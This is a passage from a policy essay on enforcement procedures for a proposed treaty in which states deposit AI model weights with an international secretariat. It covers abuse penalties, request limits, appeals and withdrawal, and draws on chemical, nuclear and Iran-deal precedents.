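If the answer is only yes or no, a penalty of 3 would be enough to deter State B at either detection rate, provided it gains nothing from publicity. Honest states could easily accept a penalty of that size. The figures are invented, but limiting what the requesting state learns seems to protect State A better than a large penalty does.

Carelessness calls for a milder response than deceit. The council could warn a careless state and require independent corroboration for its next request, even for a mild opening. It should impose heavier penalties only on strong proof that a state knew its claim was false or hid evidence against it. Otherwise, State A's friends could use findings of abuse to punish anyone who accuses it.

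### Screening before the vote

Screening by the secretariat can stop a bad request before anyone opens any material. Besides checking that the request is complete, the staff could tell the council how well the evidence supports it and whether a less intrusive opening would answer the question. Letting the staff reject a request on its merits would be risky, because powerful states would put heavy pressure on them. An unfavourable assessment would still make it harder for council members to vote for a weak request.

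Who can file requests also matters. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) stressed that the secretariat cannot start an investigation itself, so a government has to put its name to every accusation. If the deposit treaty's secretariat can file requests, as suggested earlier, State B can pass on an honest suspicion without a public quarrel, but State B could also plant a false tip and let the staff take the blame. The rules on abuse should cover deliberately false tips as well as requests.

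Another way to screen requests is to make State B ask State A for an explanation first. The CWC encourages this and gives the accused state up to ten days to reply, while the CTBT allows 48 hours. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust such consultations before it can demand an inspection. The European Union disagrees, pointing out that negotiators changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible, first make every effort", and that the text preserves the right to request an inspection.

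The European reading makes sense for a factory, because consulting first may give a guilty state time to remove evidence. That risk matters less for a sealed deposit, so a deposit treaty could reasonably require consultation for any request beyond a commitment check, once the secretariat has secured any related logs.

Requests for explanations are open to abuse too. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) observes that the CTBT's procedure could allow vexatious requests as well as pertinent ones. It also finds that formal requests under other treaties are very public, and that states build confidence more easily in private. The first exchange between State A and State B should therefore be confidential, and it should have a short deadline so that State A cannot use it to stall.

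### Review and punishment afterwards

Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the CWC's council reviews every challenge inspection once the final report is ready. It must address any concerns about whether the inspected state broke the convention, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the council finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should pay any of the cost. Both states may take part in the review.

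Even having to pay the full cost might not deter a rich state. Suppose a neutral test costs the secretariat $2 million and the secrets are worth $1 billion to State B. With the same 10 per cent chance of an opening and 50 per cent chance of a finding, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter State B, which is 100 times the cost of the test. A poor state might find $2 million prohibitive even if its suspicion were honest. Shifting the cost is fair to the other parties, who would otherwise pay for the abuse, but it only weakly deters the states with the most to gain.

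The CTBT's penalties go further. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the council can make the accuser pay for the secretariat's preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and suspend its right to serve on the council. It can do this without the approval of the full conference of parties. But these penalties apply only if the council rejects a request or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive. If the inspection is completed, the council can still review the request for abuse, but it has to rely on the treaty's general provisions for redressing problems.

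Copying this gap in a deposit treaty would be a serious mistake. A lie does the most harm when the council believes it, because the material is then opened. The penalties should apply whenever the lie is discovered, even years after the test is complete.

Suspending the right to make requests would probably hurt State B more than a bill would if State B is rich. But if State B is one of the few countries able to detect a hidden training run, suspension would also hurt the other parties, because State A would know that its most capable watcher could not file a challenge. A better penalty might be to require a second state to co-sign State B's requests for a few years. State B should still be able to send evidence to the secretariat. Suspending a council seat would do nothing in this example, because State B has none.

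The CTBT's council may also find it hard to agree on penalties. If a finding of abuse counts as a matter of substance, it needs two thirds of the 51 members, or 34 votes, so 18 members could protect the accuser by voting no or abstaining.

### Limits on the number of requests

An annual limit on each state's requests works without anyone having to prove bad faith. Even a dishonest state can make only so many requests. The limit also gives it a reason to choose carefully, since a request used for harassment is not available when it has a real suspicion.

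There is no obvious technical way to choose the number. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were meant to help because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

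The difference between three and seven inspections could have mattered a lot. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five were secret tests (invented figures). Three randomly chosen inspections would have about a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 55 per cent chance. If only one tremor were a test, the chances would be 6 and 14 per cent.

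The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets an annual limit of 20 inspections per party. The CWC does not limit how many inspections a state may request or receive. The CTBT has no comparable annual limit, but no state has to accept two inspections at once. This rule protects states from harassment, but it could also shield a guilty one. If the council approved an inspection requested by a friendly state, no other state could insist on another until it ended, which could take up to 130 days with an extension.

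A limit on how many times a state's deposits may be opened each year has the same weakness, because State A's ally could use up the quota by requesting openings of State A's harmless deposits. Limiting the requests that each state makes is safer, although State B could then ask its allies to file for it. To discourage this, the secretariat could count a request against State B's limit if State B supplied the main evidence.

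A more serious objection is that State A could use decoys to exhaust State B's limited requests. Suppose State A has one illegal model and makes 99 legal ones look equally suspicious, perhaps by running data centres at odd hours. If State B can request 20 neutral tests a year, it has a 20 per cent chance of picking the illegal model that year. The chance falls to 7 per cent with seven tests and 3 per cent with three.

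Milder openings can remove many of the decoys first. If commitment checks and readings of records don't count towards the limit, and they clear 90 of the 99 decoys, only ten suspicious models remain. Three tests then have a 30 per cent chance of finding the illegal one, seven have a 70 per cent chance, and 20 are more than enough to test all ten. The limit should therefore apply only to neutral tests and supervised access. It should not count requests that uncover a breach, random audits, or requests that the secretariat makes on its own evidence. State A could still file clever decoy records, but each false record would itself be a breach.

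### Why states have not used challenge inspections

The CWC's rules on abuse are untested because the problem has been too few requests. Greengarden found that no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2020, 23 years after the convention took effect, and there has been no sign of one since. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) was still reporting on preparations. In statements in late 2026, Britain accused Russia of repeated violations and raised reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, but asked for other kinds of investigation.

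Some states accused others of breaking the convention but did not request an inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay. Tucker attributes such reluctance to politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. Greengarden adds that if inspectors found nothing, a guilty state could claim that they had cleared it. Neither author mentions the risk of having to pay as a reason.

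Other procedures are a good explanation for why no state has requested a challenge inspection in recent years. The OPCW created a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014 and later a team to identify attackers. In July 2025 Ukraine sought an investigation that might need the support of a majority of states, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*. The CWC's blocking rule would have made a challenge inspection easier to start, but such an inspection examines a named site, and Ukraine wanted to know who had used chemicals on a battlefield. These alternatives cannot explain why no state requested an inspection in the convention's first years.

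The reluctance to request challenge inspections probably grew as they went unused. Tucker's experts thought that one or two a year would be good for the convention, and some wanted to lower the political and evidentiary threshold for a request. But by then, five years without a request had made it hard to treat one as a normal part of verification, and the first would have been a major accusation whatever its legal wording.

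This record suggests that drafters should worry about too few requests at least as much as too many. It is a weaker guide to requests for AI deposits, because the weights of a leading model may be more tempting to requesters than anything they could learn by visiting a chemical plant.

### The case for an inspection in Syria

Greengarden, then a law student, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018. On 7 April a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. A week later the allies bombed three sites, firing 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research centre. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017 and found no violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Greengarden reasons that allies who knew enough to bomb the buildings could have told inspectors where to look.

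The earlier visits left room for doubt. Syria learned of the first one on 19 January 2017 but postponed it, and the inspectors did not arrive until 25 February. They did not see every part of the site. A challenge inspection would have come at much shorter notice. Inspectors would have monitored vehicles leaving the site, and an American observer might have joined them.

Greengarden also answers the usual fears about requesting an inspection. Several states could have filed together so that none became the sole target of retaliation. Videos from Syria would have let them make their case without revealing spies. If the inspectors found nothing, the allies could have requested another inspection. The council probably would not have stopped them, since at least 12 of its 41 members had condemned Syria and supported the airstrikes.

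The request would have been worth making, but the inspection might well have found nothing. An inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let inspectors inside the perimeter, and if negotiations over the perimeter fail, the state's own proposal prevails. Chlorine also has many lawful uses, so a store of it would have proved little by itself. American officials believed that much of Syria's stock was elsewhere.

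The discoveries since Assad's fall support Greengarden's view that there was still something to find. They do not show that anything was at Barzah, and the location disclosed in 2025 became known through people who had worked in the programme. An inspection of one site could have found nothing while Syria kept weapons at another.

If State B challenges State A's deposit and the model passes, State A will want to announce that the treaty's staff have confirmed its compliance. The secretariat should report only that the deposited model passed a particular test on a particular date. State B should remain free to make another request if it finds new evidence.

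## How the inspected state can object and appeal

Penalties on State B come too late to help State A if inspectors have already opened its model without good reason. State A needs a chance to answer the request beforehand, a way to limit what inspectors learn during the opening, and a way to challenge the result. It also needs to know whether inspectors have to wait while its appeal is heard.

### Time to explain

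Once the secretariat has secured any related logs, it can send State A the request. The explanation may be as simple as a faulty meter, but State A needs time to find it.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can ask the council to obtain an explanation from another party. The council forwards the question within 24 hours, the other state has ten days to reply, and the council forwards the reply within another 24 hours, so one exchange can take 12 days. If the requesting state still has doubts 60 days after its request, it can call for a special session of all the parties. It can also demand a challenge inspection at any point, whatever the reply.

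Scher and colleagues give the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. They based the procedure on the CWC's but halved its ten-day deadline for an explanation because digital developments spread so quickly. The commentary at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies adds that even five days may be too long. The short deadlines are also meant to produce a ruling before an alarmed government resorts to sabotage or air strikes.

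Companies that deposit source code usually have a stronger right to object. Under a typical contract, the customer tells the escrow company that a condition for release has been met, such as the supplier having stopped maintaining the software. The escrow company then notifies the supplier, which often has about ten working days to object. The customer gets the code unless the supplier objects, in which case the code stays sealed until the two sides settle or an arbitrator or court decides.

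| Rules | Time to answer | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| CWC | 10 days | The accuser can still demand an inspection |
| Scher and colleagues | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | The accuser can take the case to the council |
| Source-code escrow | Often about 10 working days | The code stays sealed until someone settles the dispute |

The commercial rule would be too generous for a treaty. A commercial delay does limited harm because the customer can usually keep running the software it already has during arbitration. Under a treaty, a guilty State A would object every time, because a single letter would delay the opening by months.

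Five days, however, may be too short. State A could explain a jump in electricity use in that time, but perhaps not reconstruct a three-month training run. A treaty could set two deadlines, giving State A 36 hours to confirm that it has preserved its own records and ten days to explain them. Waiting ten days does little harm as long as the disputed model is not in use.

### Offering a less revealing proof

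State A may be willing to prove its innocence without giving full access. The CWC lets an inspected state propose an alternative, and the state must then make every reasonable effort to agree on one with the inspectors. For deposit 37, State A might offer to open a few weeks of training records and rerun one stretch of the training instead of letting the secretariat test the model.

The alternative does not have to be as accurate as the test it replaces. Suppose 90 per cent of compliant states could pass it, and so could 30 per cent of cheating ones. If the council initially puts the probability of a breach at 20 per cent, a pass lowers the odds from 1:4 to 1:12, or a probability of about 8 per cent. On the invented values used earlier, a neutral test requires a probability of at least 20 per cent, so the neutral test would no longer be justified.

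However, the offer must address the same accusation. Training records, for example, cannot show whether a model exceeds a cap on offensive cyber capability. The secretariat should therefore assess the offer before the council votes. State A should be allowed only one offer, because otherwise it could make a series of inadequate offers to gain time.

### During the opening

Under the CWC, the requesting state can send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The observer may come from a third country. The inspected state should normally accept, and the final report records any refusal. An observer from State B would add little to a neutral test, which ends in a single answer. During supervised access, that observer could learn State A's methods, so an observer from a third country would be safer.

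State A's officials should also attend the test, but they need something to check it against. Under the CWC, the director-general turns the request into a mandate for the inspectors, and the mandate must conform with the request. A deposit treaty can be more exact. The secretariat could publish a hash of the test program before decrypting the weights, and State A's officials could confirm in the sealed room that the same program is running. Seeing the questions beforehand would not help State A pass, because it can no longer alter the deposited model. But it could train its next model on them, so the staff should show the questions to as few people as possible.

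The CWC also gives an inspected state the right to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the convention. In a factory, the state might put a sheet over a machine. It cannot cover everything, because the same article obliges it to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance. Testing a model requires all of its weights, so State A has to protect its secrets by limiting the questions and answers instead. If it trained the model on military plans, a test of cyber skills should not include questions about them.

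Training code is easier to cover. State A could mark the passages it considers unrelated, and two members of the secretariat could read only those passages to check the claim. Alternatively, State A could keep its code at home and deposit only a hash, which inspectors would check the code against before reading it. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the standard text for nuclear inspection agreements, allows something similar. If a state considers the design of a facility particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine the documents on the state's premises, and the state does not have to send them to the agency. But State A could then refuse to let inspectors in, which is the problem deposits are meant to solve.

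The standard nuclear agreement also has a better rule for choosing inspectors than the two AI drafts, which let the inspected state reject every proposed inspector. The IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector and must propose someone else if the state objects. But if repeated objections impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's governing board. Under this rule, State A could reject an inspector it suspected of spying but could not block inspections by rejecting everyone.

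The nuclear agreement restricts information from an inspection to the board and to staff who need it for their work, and only as far as necessary. Scher and colleagues tell inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But their draft shares everything the technical staff learn with both the United States and China, so any secret in an inspection report on one of them would go directly to its main rival.

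### Review, erasure and compensation

A CWC inspection ends with a report that gives the facts and assesses how well the inspected state cooperated. The director-general sends the report to all the parties, followed by comments from the requesting and inspected states. Publishing State A's reply alongside the finding would also help with deposits, since a test can wrongly flag a compliant model. If State A disputes a positive result, the secretariat could run a second test built by different people.

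The staff must also erase the decrypted weights while State A's officials watch. A computer with no permanent storage or outside connection would leave less to erase. Erasure cannot rule out that someone copied the weights earlier, so controls during the opening protect State A better than a certificate of erasure afterwards.

Compensation can cover some of the remaining harm. Under the nuclear agreement, the agency must reimburse extraordinary expenses caused by its requests if it agreed to do so in advance. Claims for other damage, except damage from nuclear accidents, "shall be settled in accordance with international law", but the agreement specifies no amount or method. That is too vague for an AI treaty, because one leak could cost billions of dollars.

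Suppose each check that decrypts a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, as in the earlier example, and the secretariat makes ten such checks a year. If a leak costs the owner $5 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Fifty parties could insure against it for $1 million each a year, though no payment would restore a lost military lead. State A would have an incentive to exaggerate its loss, so the treaty would need a way to value the loss, perhaps starting from the cost of training.

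The inspected state should not receive damages merely because the test found no breach, since most justified tests will find none. Refunding its costs would be fair, but it should receive full compensation only if there was a leak or a rule was broken.

### Should an appeal halt the opening?

An appeal has suspensive effect if the opening cannot go ahead until the appeal is decided. The main argument for suspensive effect is that disclosure is permanent. If inspectors read State A's training code and a panel rules a month later that the reading was unlawful, the inspectors still know what they read.

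The argument against allowing an appeal is that a guilty state would use it simply to gain time. If State A's model is helping to plan cyberattacks, the attacks could continue while the lawyers argue. The CWC's rule favours the accuser, because the council keeps a challenge inspection under review but "its deliberations shall not delay the inspection process".

The earlier formula can help to weigh the two arguments. As before, p is the probability of a breach, V the benefit of opening a guilty state's deposit, and C the cost of opening an innocent one's. Let r be the chance that an innocent state wins its appeal, and d the share of the benefit that is lost by waiting. If guilty states always lose their appeals, halting the opening is worthwhile when

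(1 − p)rC > pdV.

When an opening is only just justified, (1 − p)C equals pV, and the condition simplifies to r > d, which means that appeals must rescue innocent states more often than delay destroys the value of the answer. The harm of the opening does not appear in this condition because the council already demands stronger evidence for more harmful openings.

Suppose one innocent state in ten wins its appeal. If waiting a month would reduce the benefit of a neutral test by 20 per cent because the model is dangerous and in use, the test should go ahead before the appeal is decided. If the appeal takes three days and would reduce the benefit by only 2 per cent, the test should wait. The length of the appeal can therefore matter more than the type of opening.

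A common compromise would let an appeal halt the handover of a copy but not a neutral test. The formula gives this some support. The council can act on a test result while it waits for a copy, so the delay loses very little. A later ruling can also repair part of the harm of an unlawful test, for example by annulling the result and barring State B from relying on it, but nothing can undo the handover of a copy. If a ruling could repair half the harm of a test, halting the test would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced the benefit by less than 5 per cent, rather than 10.

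The compromise does not settle how to handle supervised access, the hardest case. If copying requires State A's consent, as suggested earlier, State A can prevent it without an appeal. But inspectors who read code or question a model may learn things they cannot unlearn if State A later wins its appeal. Supervised access should therefore wait for a full appeal, with a fixed time limit of perhaps 30 days. A neutral test could go ahead after a three-day check that the council followed the rules, even if a longer appeal continued.

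### When a sealed deposit cannot wait

Scher and colleagues' draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. A sealed deposit needs none of these precautions because it does not change.

Waiting is still dangerous when State A keeps using or training the model. If an illegal training run takes 90 days and State B discovers it on day 50, a 40-day appeal gives State A just enough time to finish. Waiting also weakens evidence that depends on a comparison with something outside the deposit. The whistleblower's hash, for example, is useful only while the suspicious file is running in the data centre.

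The treaty could therefore let an appeal halt the opening only if State A suspends the disputed model and lets the secretariat verify the suspension. A guilty state could then no longer gain much by appealing, but an innocent one might have to switch off a service that millions of people use. If the model earns $20 million a day, a 30-day appeal would cost $600 million, and State A might give up a good case because it could not afford the appeal. The three-day check would cost $60 million, which is another reason to keep the first stage short.

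### Urgent action under nuclear inspection agreements

The standard nuclear agreement combines arbitration with a power to act in the meantime. If the state and the IAEA fail to settle a dispute another way, either can demand arbitration. Each names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If either side fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators fail to choose a chair within a further 30, the president of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment on request. Any decision needs two of the three votes and binds both sides.

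Under paragraph 18, the board can nevertheless require a state to act "without delay", even during a dispute, if it decides that the action is essential and urgent for verifying that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. Arbitration therefore does not suspend the state's duty to act in urgent cases. The agreement does not specify what happens in other cases.

A state cannot seek arbitration over the board's most serious decision, a finding under paragraph 19 that the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material. Paragraph 22 excludes both the finding and any action that follows from it. Before acting on the finding, the board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance. Paragraph 22 does not exclude an urgent demand under paragraph 18, so a state could apparently comply with the demand and challenge it at the same time.

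Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, explain that governments wanted to keep arbitrators from weakening the agency's power to judge non-compliance. The agency has reported six states to the UN Security Council, and none of them could have gone to arbitration over it. No one has used arbitration for a lesser dispute either. Fisher and Mayhew think the first use would be highly political and that losing would damage the agency's credibility.

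A deposit treaty could copy the urgency rule almost word for word, with a separate council vote on whether a test is too urgent to wait. It should not copy the exclusion, because wrongly opening a deposit may do permanent harm, whereas the IAEA's board can issue a finding without causing the state any irreversible loss. The treaty could also send minor disputes, such as arguments over the cost of a routine audit, to the appeal procedure to keep it in use.

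### The 24-day clock in the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal set a timetable for settling disputes over access to undeclared sites, because inspectors had spent years arguing with Iran about such visits.

According to *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, the dispute went to a Joint Commission of the eight parties. The commission had seven days to decide, and Iran had another three to comply, for a total of 24 days. A decision needed five votes, so the Americans and Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China if they agreed. The annex on procedure, published by the European External Action Service, required the commission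 to meet within three days for such a dispute, instead of the usual week.

The clock was less strict than it looked because, as a letter in The Washington Times (2015) pointed out, it started only after the IAEA had explained its concerns, received Iran's answer and found it inadequate, and that stage had no deadline. Whether the commission's decisions were binding was also open to argument. NIAC calls them binding, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that under the text the commission would only "advise" on the "necessary means" of resolving the problem.

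The majority also depended on who remained in the deal. After the United States withdrew in 2018, the four European members would have needed a fifth vote from Russia, China or Iran itself. The members of a deposit treaty's appeal body should therefore keep their seats until a case is over, even if their governments leave the treaty.

Twenty-four days is a reasonable length for a whole appeal over a sealed deposit, though it is a long time to keep inspectors out of a data centre, where somebody could wipe the disks in an afternoon. A treaty should count the twenty-four days from the day State A receives the request, so that neither side can prolong an untimed exchange of questions.

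### The snapback of UN sanctions

The Iran deal's other procedure dealt with serious breaches. The Joint Commission first had 15 days to resolve a complaint. Foreign ministers, a three-member Advisory Board or both then had another 15 days. The commission had a final five days to consider the board's non-binding opinion. If the complaint was unresolved after 35 days, the complaining party could notify the UN Security Council.

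The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, then reversed the usual effect of a veto. The council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically unless the council decided otherwise, so a permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days, the council's president had to, so members could not prevent the vote by declining to propose one.

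Britain, France and Germany sent a notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to keep the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, but their draft failed by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported that the council had determined Iran was in serious breach, but the council never voted on that question and had only declined to continue the relief.

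Russia and China considered the notification invalid. Security Council Report (2025) describes their argument that the Europeans had lost the right to use the procedure by failing to keep their own side of the deal. UN News (2025) reported that the Russian ambassador also accused them of skipping the dispute procedure. CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster, made the same point about the procedure's 35 days. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a party that believed there had been a serious breach.

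Britain can rely on paragraph 11 of the resolution, which requires only the notification, and on paragraph 10, which only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's own procedures first. The other side can rely on the deal itself, which is attached to the resolution and under which the notification is supposed to describe good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The Europeans had referred Iran to that process in January 2020, so the argument is partly about whether an unfinished complaint from five years earlier was enough.

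No court or panel was responsible for deciding whether the notification was valid. If it was, six older resolutions are in force again; if not, the remaining restrictions ended when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Each government can act on its own reading, but a deposit is either open or closed. If six key holders accepted State B's request as valid and three did not, the six could open the deposit, and a later ruling in favour of the three could not undo that. The quick check before an opening should therefore include whether the request is valid, and the treaty should state in one place whether consultation is compulsory.

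The snapback also let accusers vote on their own complaint. Britain and France were both permanent members, so either one alone could have brought the sanctions back. That may be tolerable for sanctions, which the council can lift again. If a deposit treaty gave State B the same power, State A would have no real chance of stopping an opening.

### Who should hear the appeal

The council could reconsider its decision within days, but it would be reviewing its own work. An independent body needs to decide nearly as fast.

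| Appeal body | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The council itself | Days | It is judging its own decision |
| Advisory board, as in the Iran deal | 15 days | Nobody has to follow its opinion |
| Three arbitrators, as in nuclear agreements | Up to 60 days to fill the seats, then a hearing | The chair usually decides |
| International Court of Justice | Often years | The opening is over, or the delay is intolerable |
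| Standing panel of five | Days for a quick check, weeks for a full appeal | States must agree on the members in advance |

The CWC encourages its parties to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. In disputes over a deposit, the court would be better suited to claims for compensation, because those can wait.

Three arbitrators are faster, but if each side names one and both vote for the side that named them, the chair decides alone. The tribunal is then right only as often as the chair, for example 80 per cent of the time. If five independent members were each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority would be right in about 94 per cent of cases. This advantage shrinks if all five members rely on the same misleading report, as it does for the council.

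A standing panel therefore looks best, provided the parties choose its members before any dispute begins. State A should appeal against the treaty organisation, because the council made the decision, and State B should be free to submit evidence. The panel should examine whether the council followed the rules, whether the opening fits the accusation and whether it protects unrelated secrets. The panel should not make its own estimate of the probability of a breach, because every losing side would then appeal in the hope of a more favourable one. But if State A can show that the evidence was forged, the panel should send the request back to the secretariat for a new assessment, even if the council followed the rules.

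### If State A refuses or withdraws

If the depository holds both the file and the key, State A cannot prevent access, but it can still ignore the request for an explanation, boycott the opening or refuse to help the staff run the model. The council should then proceed without State A and appoint observers from a third country in its place. If State A refused to show the staff how to run the model, it should lose the right to complain later that they ran it badly.

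After a proven breach, Scher and colleagues would let the council order more monitoring, demand the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. A harsh response can end cooperation. Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Extra monitoring is a safer first step when a state is still willing to remain in the treaty.

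A state that expects to lose may withdraw from the treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state's nuclear inspection agreement lasts only while the state is a member, so withdrawing also ends the inspections. North Korea threatened to do this when it gave notice of withdrawal in 1993. A deposit treaty should keep a state answerable after it withdraws for what it did as a member. The rule suggested earlier, that the deposit stays sealed while a request is pending, should also cover appeals.

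The CWC requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. Ten days for an explanation, four for the council to decide and 30 for an appeal would fit within that period. Arbitration might not, since appointing the arbitrators alone could take 60 days. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. It would also remain exposed to military action if it later tried to build superintelligent AI. They acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they can readily find in past treaties. The terms might also discourage states from joining.

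Keeping the deposit would put much less pressure on State A, which still has its own copy of the weights and can go on using the model. The deposit is valuable mainly as evidence of what State A had built before it left. After the last case ends, the depository should return or destroy the deposit with State A's officials present. If the depository could keep it indefinitely, a state considering joining would have to assume that a hostile council might one day open its models after the state had lost any right to object.
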